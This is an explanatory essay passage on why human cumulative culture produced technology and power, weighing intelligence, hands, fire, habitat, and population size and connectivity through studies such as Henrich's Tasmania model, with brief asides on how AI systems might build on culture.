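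*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) offers an explanation of why some cultures run out of improvements. Every technique exploits some natural phenomenon, a reliable effect such as a sharp edge cutting softer material. A group can refine its use of one phenomenon only up to a limit. For example, when experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird in a pair of homing pigeons with a new one, the pairs found better and better routes home, but the improvement had to end because no route is shorter than a straight line.

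To get past such a limit, a group has to use a new phenomenon. Some chimpanzees bite the ends of branches to make crude spears for hunting bushbabies, small primates that sleep in tree holes. Biting crushes and wets the fibres, so even skilful biting can't make the spears very sharp. A stone flake cuts the wood cleanly and can make a much sharper point. Further sharpening eventually makes the point so thin that it breaks, unless someone hardens it in a fire.

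Each newly discovered phenomenon also makes others easier to find. People who keep a fire burning will eventually notice that it softens food, hardens wood and turns some plant material into glue. Glue is not much use by itself, but someone with a stone blade and a wooden shaft can use it to make a spear. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but they could do almost nothing with this because they lacked the other discoveries that make electricity useful.

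The best explanation here of how culture produces power is that it lets people do new things. A better route home lets a pigeon make the same trip faster, whereas fire lets people do many things they couldn't do before, including things nobody had in mind when they first kept a fire going. Some of these new abilities give people power over other animals and other people. An animal can use its teeth to defend itself against a rival that bites, but not against an arrow shot from fifty metres away.

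Calling human culture open-ended partly restates what needs explaining, and we know only that it hasn't stopped yet. Natural phenomena are also hard to count, so one could describe almost any large improvement as the use of a new one. Morgan's suggestion about goals within goals does offer an explanation, but it concerns what individual minds can do. If it is right, intelligence is part of what makes human culture different.

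### Did brains stop mattering?

Human skulls from about 300,000 years ago already held brains of roughly modern size, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) points out that the great leap in human understanding was recent and gradual, and attributes it to cultural evolution as much as to biological evolution. He presumes that early humans had about the same potential to learn as people do now, but he does not conclude that brains made no difference.

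His assumption about early humans is reasonable. Children all over the world learn to read and do algebra, including those whose ancestors settled in Australia some 50,000 years ago, so the ability is probably at least that old. The assumption is less certain for the earliest *Homo sapiens*, whose brains were as large as ours but less round. The modern shape developed gradually, perhaps until 35,000 years ago, and nobody knows how much that change affected thinking.

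People already had considerable power before they farmed. According to Lewis and Laland's summary of the archaeology, earlier human species were living outside Africa, hunting and using fire by about 1.8 million years ago, and hunting big game by 300,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago and the Americas by at least 15,000 years ago. Foragers lived in deserts, rainforests and Arctic tundra without farms, metal or states. No other large animal had lived across all of these habitats.

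Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest land animals, such as giant kangaroos and ground sloths, around or after the time people arrived. Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans for much longer, lost far fewer, which suggests that hunting played a considerable part.

So foragers may have changed the wildlife of whole continents tens of thousands of years before anyone planted a field. If we date human dominance from then, it came roughly 250,000 years after modern-sized brains instead of nearly 290,000, which is still a very long delay. The extinctions are also weaker evidence of power than they seem, because the hunters presumably wanted meat and weren't trying to wipe out species like the ground sloth. But small groups of people did get that meat, from animals many times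 their own weight.

Tools were changing during the delay, as the cultural explanation requires. Lewis and Laland date some of the earliest barbed harpoon points, found in Africa, to between 65,000 and 90,000 years ago. Needles, elaborate shelters and more varied toolkits appeared between 35,000 and 45,000 years ago. Needles let people sew the well-fitting clothes they need to survive a Siberian winter.

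Brains may still have made a difference. Something that stays the same can't explain why something else changed, but the change may still depend on it. A barn fire needs oxygen, even though the oxygen was there for years before the fire. And if every invention makes further inventions easier, progress will be very slow for a long time and then fast, so we should expect a long delay even if modern brains started the process.

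Further back, brains did change, roughly tripling in size over the last three million years. Stone tools appeared and improved over the same period, so the timing can't separate the effects of larger brains from those of culture. Each may have driven the other. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and learning from others evolve together once copying is accurate enough. Copying had to be about 85% accurate when most individuals already learned from others, and close to 100% accurate when they started out learning alone. That would help explain why so few species have evolved this way.

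### How much intelligence does culture need?

Someone has to think of the improvements, and others have to see which ones are worth copying, so culture may seem to be just intelligence at work over a longer time.

Refining an existing technique takes surprisingly little intelligence. In one experiment that Derex describes, people tried to make a wheel roll faster by sliding weights along its four spokes, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Each participant built on earlier participants' results, and the wheels got faster without anyone needing to understand why. Over several centuries, the sound holes of violins and their ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which doubled how efficiently the air inside resonates. Makers could have arrived at this shape just by copying imperfectly and keeping the instruments that sounded best.

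Reasoning can even do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's point that amounts of cyanide too small to taste are still dangerous over time. A cook who reasoned that she could stop halfway because the root already tasted fine would slowly poison her family.

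Finding new phenomena to exploit is more demanding. A chimpanzee that happens to crack a nut gets an immediate reward and will probably try it again, but bending a springy stick brings no reward. Derex argues that to make a bow from the stick, someone has to see it as a means to a later end and do work that may fail. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) studied how people and simple learning programs made virtual tools. They found that human reasoning contributed a lot to innovation, but groups still made more complex things than any isolated individual could in the same time.

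Intelligence also helps people keep the skills they already have. If the young net-makers are clever enough to notice and correct half of their mistakes, their accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the longest skill the village can keep goes from 21 steps to 43. The same cleverness would help someone much less if they had no net-maker to learn from.

So a defender of the gorilla argument can fairly say that more intelligent agents would build up culture faster. How much faster depends on the existing culture they can build on, and an AI system trained on human text starts with much of what people have written down. It also depends on whether they can make what they think of. An animal might understand that a bent stick could throw a smaller one, but it couldn't string the bow without something like hands.

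## How much do hands and habitat matter?

Where an animal lives matters as well as how it is built. Stringing a bow, for example, takes two hands or something that can do their work, but it also takes wood, cord and a place where they stay put when let go.

Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, surveyed clever animals, living and extinct, to find out how often evolution has produced the preconditions for a technological species. Mussini's minimum list is high general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture. By this count, clever, social, tool-using animals have evolved separately at least eight times, all within roughly the last 100 million years. The eight groups are octopuses and their relatives, parrots, the crow family, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys, and New World monkeys. The dates rest largely on brain size relative to body size, a crude measure, but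 biologists have observed the tool use directly.

The biologist E. O. Wilson gave a stricter list in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012). According to the anthropologist Cadell Last's summary in Scientific American, *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*, a species must live on land, have a large body and grasping hands, eat meat, and control fire before it can develop advanced technology.

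All the animals in this table are good at solving new problems:

| Animals | Social life | Tools in the wild | Culture | Manipulator | Habitat | Adults live alongside their young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apes | Mostly yes | Several kinds, some of them made | Yes | Hands | Land | Yes |
| Dolphins | Yes | Sponges, in a few groups | Yes | Mouth | Sea | Yes |
| Elephants | Yes | Branches as fly swats | Some social learning | Trunk | Land | Yes |
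| Crows and parrots | Yes | Hooks, probes and wedges, in a few species | In some species | Beak and feet | Land | Yes |
| Octopuses | Mostly no | Portable shelters, jets of water | Little evidence | Eight arms | Sea | No |

Apes meet every condition in the table, and some crows come close. Neither has technology that accumulates as ours does, though Mussini notes that regional differences in New Caledonian crows' tools may reflect stepwise changes to an older design. So an animal can meet all these conditions and still have very little control over the world.

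### What a manipulator allows

A limb can't become good at making things if the animal needs it for something else. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that bats need their forelimbs to fly, horses need theirs to run, and whales need theirs to paddle and keep their balance. Humans walk on two legs, so they can carry a spear all day and have it ready when a deer appears. They can also press the thumb against the fingertips to hold a needle, and use the two hands for different jobs. When someone strikes a sharp flake from a stone, for instance, one hand holds the stone at the right angle while the other hits it.

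Other body parts can do some of what hands do. Captive elephants use their trunks to operate a range of tools they would never encounter in the wild. New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs with their beaks, and Goffin's cockatoos make a set of different tools and use them in sequence. Mussini concludes that complex technology doesn't require primate-like limbs.

That is right for hooked twigs, and weaverbirds tie knots in grass with beak and foot. But a New Caledonian crow weighs only about 300 grams. Wilson, quoted in Spiked's *No, ants are nothing like human beings* (2013), thought that an animal of less than a kilogram would have too small a brain for advanced reasoning and couldn't make and control a fire with its body. His point about brains looks doubtful, because ravens do about as well as great apes on the same tests. His point about bodies is better, because a crow could feed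 a fire with twigs but couldn't drag a log to it or swing a hammer.

### Why fire needs land

In Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson’s New Take on Human Nature*, Wilson argues that a species must live on land to develop advanced technology, because "progress in technology beyond knapped stones and wooden shafts requires fire." He concludes that no porpoise or octopus, however brilliant, could ever invent a forge.

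*The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) explains how early metalworking depended on oxygen in the air. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C. From the first metalworkers to the early industrial era, people reached the heat they needed by burning wood or charcoal in air. Experiments with burning paper suggest that fire is impossible below about 16% oxygen and hard to start below 18.5%. Today's air is 21% oxygen. Animals can live on less, and Balbi and Frank think about 12% is enough for one the size of the smallest mammals. A planet could therefore have intelligent animals but no fire. Life in the sea is an extreme case, since water holds little oxygen and quickly carries heat away.

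Balbi and Frank consider other sources of heat, such as focused sunlight, hot rock and natural nuclear reactions. None is as portable, widespread and easy to master as burning wood. Hot springs on the deep sea floor reach about 400°C, which is hot enough to melt tin and lead but not copper.

Last objects that nobody can rule out underwater technology on the basis of one technological species. But Wilson's argument doesn't depend on how many species we have seen, because wood won't burn under water on any planet. We don't know how far a species could get without fire, but metal may matter less than Wilson suggests. People had settled most of the world's land and were killing its largest animals long before anyone smelted copper, although they did have fire.

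Water also makes simple tools less useful. Fewer than 1% of known animal genera (groups of closely related species) include any tool users, and tool use seems even rarer under water than on land. *Tool use by aquatic animals* (Mann and Patterson, 2013), as summarized in *Tool use as adaptation* (Biro, Haslam and Rutz, 2013), suggests that this is because streamlined bodies are bad at handling things, water slows a pounding blow, and there is hardly anything to pick up away from the seabed. Sea animals are also harder to watch, so biologists have probably missed some cases.

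Tools also drift away in water. When capuchin monkeys crack nuts, the stones and broken shells stay where they are, and young monkeys practise with them. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some dolphins wear sponges on their beaks while they search the seabed for fish, but a strong current carries off the used sponges. *The fourth dimension of tool use*, by Fragaszy and colleagues, compares the two cases and suggests that the loss of the sponges may be one reason few dolphins there learn the technique. If so, the sea makes it harder to pass on skills as well as to make things.

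### An octopus has nobody to learn from

An octopus can solve puzzles, rearrange its den and throw debris at its neighbours, and members of at least one species carry materials to use later as shelter. But shallow-water octopuses usually live only a year or two, according to *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*. The female breeds once, guards her eggs for one to three months and dies around the time they hatch.

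So if an octopus finds a better way to open a crab, she can't pass it on to her young, who start with only what their genes provide. In principle they could learn from unrelated adults, but most octopuses live alone and cannibalism is common. Researchers writing in Inference (2021) say there is very little uncontroversial evidence that octopuses and their relatives learn from one another, though there is plenty that they learn on their own.

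A longer life wouldn't be enough to change this, because experienced adult octopuses and young ones would still not live side by side. Some deep-sea octopuses probably live seven to ten years, but they also die once their eggs have hatched. Robison, Seibel and Drazen (2014) report in *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period* that one of these species guards its eggs longer than any other known animal.

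Hormones cause the mother's death. *First known observations of brooding, development, and hatching of fertilized eggs* describes experiments in which brooding females began eating again, abandoned their eggs and lived longer after their optic gland was removed. Evolution can also reverse the pattern of breeding once and then dying, for example by splitting one clutch into several batches, according to the 2026 review *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*. Octopuses might therefore escape this limit one day, but they would also have to become more sociable.

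### Are hands enough, and are they necessary?

Chimpanzees show that hands aren't enough. A chimpanzee has a short thumb and a weaker pinch than a person, but making a sharp edge doesn't require a human hand. Mussini points out that monkeys pounding stones produce flakes that are virtually indistinguishable from what may be some of the earliest cutting tools. The monkeys make these flakes by accident and don't cut anything with them.

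Even with human hands and a human brain, people can't do much without learning from others. Biro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chappell and colleagues asked children aged four to seven to solve an unfamiliar problem by altering a tool. Seeing someone else transform the tool helped the children, but verbal prompts, extra time and a chance to explore the materials didn't.

Whether hands are necessary is harder to test. Dolphins have culture but no hands, and their technology hasn't built up. The best-studied case is the dolphins that use sponges to forage. Patterson and Mann (2011), in *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, searched the seabed with sponges themselves to see what the dolphins were hunting. They found fish that bury themselves in rubble and have no swim bladder, which makes them hard to detect by echo. A dolphin has to poke through the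 rubble to find these fish, and the sponge protects its beak. Calves learn the technique from their mothers.

Hands alone probably wouldn't have changed much for dolphins. They also have no fire, few materials and tools that float away, and any of these could be why their tool use hasn't advanced beyond sponges. Sponge users don't have more calves than other dolphins either, so there may be little advantage in improving the technique. Sea otters have nimble forepaws, break shellfish with stones and pass tool use on from mother to pup, yet their technology hasn't built up either.

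The better argument for hands is that human technology grew because people used tools to make other tools, which requires holding one object and working on it with another. Some tools need no grip, though. Humpback whales trap prey inside rings of bubbles, which *Solitary humpback whales manufacture bubble-nets as tools to increase prey intake* classes as tools that the whales make. But a whale can't keep a bubble net, attach a handle to it or use it to make a better one. A species starting from nothing therefore almost certainly needs some kind of manipulator, though not necessarily a hand.

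This doesn't hold for an individual in a society that already has technology. A paralysed engineer can design a bridge and have other people build it, and an AI system might likewise act through people or robots.

### What one technological species can tell us

Humans are the only technological species we know of, so any human trait could look essential to technology. Humans have chins, for example, but nobody thinks technology requires them, because nobody can say how a chin would help a toolmaker. We can only show that hands and fire are different by explaining how they help.

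A single case is also weak evidence of how probable technology was. Only a technological species asks the question, so it will always find that technology arose on its own planet, however unlikely that was. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports a statistical analysis by the astronomer David Kipping that takes the timing of life on Earth into account. The analysis gives odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges.

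In *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) nevertheless try to learn something about the sea from the fact that humans live on land. They think planets with oceans and no land are common. If technology arose equally easily in both habitats, the odds of a technological species living on land might be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Our existence on land would then be a strange coincidence, unless technology arises less readily in oceans, has less time to do so there, or needs conditions that few ocean worlds offer. This argument fits Wilson's view but supports it only weakly, because it treats humans as a typical member of a group that may have no other members.

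Other clever animals are better evidence than humans are, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not crows had become clever. Mussini takes the eight separate origins as a sign that the preconditions aren't hard to evolve. Lineweaver had argued against this kind of inference in *Paleontological Tests* (2007). Animals share billions of years of ancestry, so they may evolve big brains in parallel because they inherited the same equipment, such as a head. Mussini answers with the octopus, whose last common ancestor with us probably had no brain. This is a good answer about brains, but a weaker one about social life and culture, because the octopus is the most independent of the eight cases and also has the least of both. Three of the other cases are primates.

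Mussini also argues from timing that the last step, from clever tool users to technology, wasn't very improbable. We can check this with a formula from the physicist Brandon Carter, discussed in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). The chance of completing *n* very improbable steps by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*^*n*. A single such step, if it happens at all, is therefore equally likely to happen at any point in the time available. By Mussini's estimates, clever tool users could exist for about 1,300 million years, and technology appeared within the first 100 million. If the step was very improbable, the chance of it happening that early is 100/1,300, or about 8%, which counts somewhat against its being so improbable. But if we count from the first animals, technology took 580 of a possible 1,780 million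 years, and the chance is 33%, too high to count much against a very improbable step.

If technology isn't so improbable, the lack of a second technological species needs another explanation. Humans may simply have been first. Mussini finds no good candidates among extinct animals, since even the brainiest dinosaurs had brains about as large for their bodies as those of ostriches and chickens. Mills and colleagues point out that the first species to fill a niche can keep others out. Apes, for example, are unlikely to develop farming while people are clearing their forests. Mussini thinks the descendants of living apes, monkeys, crows, parrots or dolphins could in principle become technological within roughly ten million years, though dolphins would still have no way to light a fire.

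Neanderthals are the closest thing to a second case. They had brains as large as ours, used fire and made tools from several parts. They died out, and researchers still debate whether *Homo sapiens* was responsible. Because they were close relatives with much the same hands, their case doesn't show whether a species could manage without hands. But both they and our own ancestors met every condition in the table for hundreds of thousands of years without developing farming or metalworking.

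## Do larger and better connected populations build more?

Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* were few, and most of them probably met hardly anyone beyond their own band and its neighbours. This may be part of why their technology changed so slowly. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that small, isolated societies seldom come up with useful inventions and tend to lose complex ones. If so, people with modern brains and good hands could have made only simple things for a very long time because too few of them were in touch with one another.

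### A formula for gaining and losing skill

Henrich (2004) modeled a version of this idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. The model represents each person's skill as a score. In a group of *N* people learning to make fishing nets, for example, every learner copies the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than she is, because they miss details or remember steps wrongly. A few end up better, usually through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works.

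When learners copy a teacher, the typical learner falls short by an amount *a*, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Learners' results also vary, and *b* measures how widely. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

The next generation will copy the best of these learners, so we need to know how good that person is likely to be. A single learner ends up, on average, at −*a* + 0.577*b* compared with the teacher. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the curve's long tail.) The best of *N* learners beats the average learner by *b* times ln *N*, the natural logarithm of *N*. So the best person's skill, and the group's average with it, changes in each generation by

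−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows when this change is positive and declines when it is negative. The change is zero at the smallest group size that can keep a skill, which is *N* = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

| Difficulty of the skill (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 227 | +2.87*b* | +1.26*b* |
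| 7 | 616 | +1.87*b* | +0.26*b* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87*b* | −0.74*b* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13*b* | −1.74*b* |

When *a*/*b* is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher. In a group of 616, at least one learner does in 43% of generations. Because the distribution of learners' skill has a long tail, those gains are just large enough to offset the losses in the other 57%.

Because of the logarithm, each additional learner helps less than the last. Multiplying the number of learners by ten adds only 2.3*b* to the change per generation. Making a skill easier to learn, so that *a*/*b* falls from 9 to 7, helps as much as multiplying the population by 7.4. The formula also implies that varied mistakes help, since a larger *b* gives the group more lucky mistakes to copy.

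Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. In his model, two groups can still end up with very different technology just because one has more people to learn from.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left some 200 kilometres of water in its place. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich halves this number because men and women did different work, then leaves out children and people too old to learn new skills, and gets about 800 learners for any one skill.

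Suppose that contact with the mainland had once kept the number at 4,000, and that it then fell to 800. The table shows that the Tasmanians would go on improving a skill with an *a*/*b* of 7, though more slowly, but would start to lose one with an *a*/*b* of 8. So the model predicts that an isolated people will keep simple skills and lose difficult ones.

Henrich finds this pattern in the archaeology. Tasmanian stone tools kept improving slightly. But at Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones disappeared across the island at around the same time. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met had no nets, fishhooks, spear-throwers or boomerangs. They wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, while people across the strait had snug possum-skin cloaks.

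Henrich argues that climate doesn't explain why the Tasmanians lacked these things. He compares them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in similar cold and wind and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Ona and Yahgan had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn canoes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

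### Did the Tasmanians lose anything difficult?

Four researchers disputed this account in two papers. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point out that bone points are the only artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians were still making bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. A population large enough to preserve those skills should also have been able to preserve the skill of making bone points.

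This is a serious objection because, under the model, people should lose difficult skills first. Henrich suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so tailoring may have been the difficult skill they lost. But they could also have given up tailoring because they no longer needed it. It isn't even certain that they fished, since the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

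Henrich had also written that the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more. According to the critics' other paper, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, these figures go back to an archaeologist who compared the Tasmanians with a rough guess for several mainland peoples combined. They give systematic counts of the tools that five Aboriginal peoples used to get food:

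| People | Kinds of tool | Parts in those tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but weren't outliers. That's fair for the number of tools, but the tools of the two mainland peoples, the Pitapita and the Arrernte, had about three to four times as many parts. The Tiwi, who match the Tasmanians, lived on two islands 50 kilometres off the coast and had little contact with anyone else, as Henrich had noted. The table therefore supports Henrich more than his critics allow. However, Groote Eylandt is also an island, and five peoples is a very small sample.

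The Tasmanian case is therefore weak support for the model. The Tasmanians probably had simpler equipment than most mainland peoples, but nobody has shown that they once had much more and forgot how to make it.

### Whom do people copy?

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, population size did not affect skill. When people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range.

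Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that hardly anyone learns in only one of these ways. Aka foragers in central Africa mostly say that a parent taught them, but boys and young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from respected shamans. Khanty men in Siberia learn to make skis from their parents, then borrow features from other people's skis or try out their own. People seem to start with their parents and switch when they see someone clearly better. They are more likely to meet such a person in a large population. This part of the reply is convincing. Vaesen, one of the critics, had also tested the model himself in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that it largely held up under more cautious assumptions.

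The mathematical part of the reply is weaker. In his original paper, Henrich multiplies the whole formula for the change in skill by *p*, the share of learning that comes from the best person rather than from parents. Skill then changes more slowly, but the group needs no more learners than before to maintain it. But if *p* is zero, the formula gives no change, which means that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. It's hard to see why copying a parent should be so much easier than copying anyone else. If it is just as hard, the change is roughly −*a* + *b*(0.577 + *p* ln *N*). If half of all learning came from the best person, a skill with an *a*/*b* of 7 would then need about 380,000 learners instead of 616.

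This figure is too high, because differences between families would add up over time and put the best net-maker further above the average. But the size of group that a skill needs must depend on how often people learn from someone other than their parents.

The critics also doubt that a drop in skill would make people give up a tool. A village whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 may keep using them, practise more or trade for food. Henrich and colleagues answer that tools often fail all at once. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows stop working, and then nobody has a reason to learn how to make arrows.

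### Counting people and tools

Islands are a good place to test the theory, because the sea makes it easier to tell who was in contact with whom. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Between the two, the number of kinds of tool about doubles for each tenfold increase in population. The fit is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43. But larger populations still had more tools, and tools with more parts, after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how closely anthropologists had studied each society.

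*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) reports a similar result for 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts.

The results are different for hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only the two on food producers support population size. The other six include comparisons of 20 and 49 forager groups from around the world and of 85 groups in western North America. In these comparisons, environmental risk was usually the best predictor of complex technology. People who may go hungry in a bad season seem to make more specialised tools. Another study found that the number of types of stone points in Texas over more than 12,000 years varied with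 global temperature but not with population.

Henrich and colleagues think this count is misleading. They say that three of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data, and that a fourth, on fishing in California, doesn't test anything. The second complaint seems unfair. The Californians switched from nets to hooks while their population was falling, and the study tested whether they had forgotten how to use nets or had found that hooks now gave better returns. Forgetting should have been slow and sent people back to an older method, but the change was quick and the hooks were a new kind. The complaint about repeated data is fair, and it leaves about four independent negative results against two positive ones.

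Vaesen and colleagues also offer a rival explanation for the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, and a blacksmith who works iron all day will get very good at it, even with only a few other smiths to learn from. Neither of the two supportive studies accounted for this.

### How many learners is a population worth?

The reply's main objection is that the forager studies counted the wrong people. *N* in the formula is the effective population size, meaning the number of independent learners a population is equivalent to. A band of 50 whose members constantly visit their neighbours may be learning from thousands of people. A census of the band, or even of everyone who speaks its language, would miss this. Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Ache foragers in Paraguay learn from networks that reach far beyond their own bands.

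The effective size of a population can also be far below its headcount. Henrich estimated that the 4,000 Tasmanians had an effective size of 800 learners. The effective size is even smaller when people always make the same mistakes as each other. If 1,000 learners belong to 100 families and everyone in a family makes exactly the same errors, the village gets only 100 chances of a lucky improvement per generation. In the extreme case, all the learners are identical, which might turn out to be true of many copies of one AI system.

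Henrich had already raised the point about headcounts, and Collard and colleagues answer it in two ways. First, researchers mostly estimated forager populations by the same method as farming populations, and nobody objects to the farming results. Second, foragers tend to have the most complex tools in harsh, unproductive places. If Henrich were right, those places would need to have the largest effective populations, but foragers live more densely where food is plentiful.

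A defender of the theory might say this doesn't settle the matter, because population density doesn't measure contact. Foragers in poor country often travel long distances and keep up friendships with faraway groups who can take them in during a drought, so even a thinly spread people may have many others to learn from. But the defender then needs to measure how many. Otherwise, any negative result can be blamed on a bad count, and the theory becomes very hard to test.

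The same difficulty affects attempts to explain the burst of art, ornaments and new tools that archaeologists associate with modern behaviour. Powell, Shennan and Thomas proposed in 2009 that the burst came when populations became dense enough. In their model, migration between groups has the same effect as a larger population. But newer genetic estimates suggest that the burst came to Europe when its population was at a historic low, and to Africa when the population was shrinking. The model also did much worse than Henrich's in Vaesen's robustness tests. Population growth remains only a possible explanation.

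### Experiments on group size

In a laboratory study, *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) put people into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. The players saw how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complicated one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. They could see how well others in their group did and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the complicated one for good, as Henrich's model predicts.

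Some teams have found that larger groups do better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment with paper planes in which larger groups did worse. Each participant saw planes made by one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw one earlier plane. Those who saw more had better designs to choose from, but may have had too much to remember.

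Paper planes are a poor test of the theory, though. People working alone improved about as much as those who saw one design, so there was little to gain from copying. Henrich's model is about skills that people can't easily work out for themselves. The experiment does show that searching through many examples takes time and attention, which the model leaves out.

Bell's study of women weavers in Tonga comes closer to real life. The women were learning a difficult technique that Tongans had lost after European contact and were reconstructing from an old piece in a museum. Bell found that the learners' skills followed the lopsided curve that Henrich had assumed. From their results, Bell estimated *a* and *b* and concluded that the technique could plausibly die out again if the teachers weren't skilled enough. The study supports the model's account of learning, but it doesn't test whether a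 larger group would have done better.

### Why too much contact can hurt

When people can all see each other's work, they may all copy the same early success and stop looking for alternatives. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with a game in which players combined ingredients to make a remedy. Some groups were fully connected. Others had the same number of players, divided into subgroups with limited contact. The fully connected groups quickly settled on similar recipes. The partly connected groups developed different recipes and later combined them into complex remedies that no fully connected group reached.

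The game rewarded partial connection because the best remedies needed discoveries from separate lines of work. With only one good line to follow, full connection would probably have worked better. But real technology also offers many chances to combine discoveries. A spear, for example, combines a stone blade, a wooden shaft and glue.

Combining inventions also changes how population size matters, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of inventions. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models populations that invent things separately and then combine them when people migrate. In this model, small differences in population size have disproportionately large effects on how much each population knows. Under Henrich's logarithm, by contrast, each extra person adds less, but his model covers one skill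 and this one covers the whole stock of inventions. Most possible pairs are useless, so the number of pairs greatly overstates the real gain from combining.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) likewise treats contact between groups as a way to produce new inventions by combining existing ones, separate from the benefit of having more inventors. If contact varies from place to place, population size alone will predict technology poorly, which may be one reason the studies' findings conflict.

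There is some evidence of the same effect in chimpanzees. Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared genetic traces of past migration with the foraging techniques recorded at 35 sites. Populations linked by past migration tended to share their most complex techniques, which use several tools in sequence. Female chimpanzees usually move to another group when they grow up and could have carried the techniques with them. The study can't show that they did, but its findings fit the experiments discussed earlier, in which chimpanzees learned from a trained companion what none had worked out alone. If few females bring a new technique with them, that would help explain why chimpanzee culture has built up so little.

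### Population over the long run

The economist Michael Kremer applies the idea to all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves twice as fast with twice as many people. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, so population should have grown faster as it got larger.

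Suppose a population is growing by 0.1% a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever its size does. It will take 500 years to double, then 250, then 125. This can't go on forever, because the formula gives an infinite population after 1,000 years. World population grew roughly like this until the 1960s, but growth has slowed since then as people in richer countries had fewer children.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the people had died out. The ranking matches the size of the regions, but there are only five, and they differed in other ways. Australia, for example, had few plants and animals that people could farm.

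The main objection is that technology also raises population, so their growing together doesn't show how much of the progress came from having more people. Kremer builds both effects into his model and relies on the acceleration as evidence. But progress would also speed up if each invention made the next one easier, even with a constant number of inventors. Estimates of prehistoric populations are too rough to separate these explanations.

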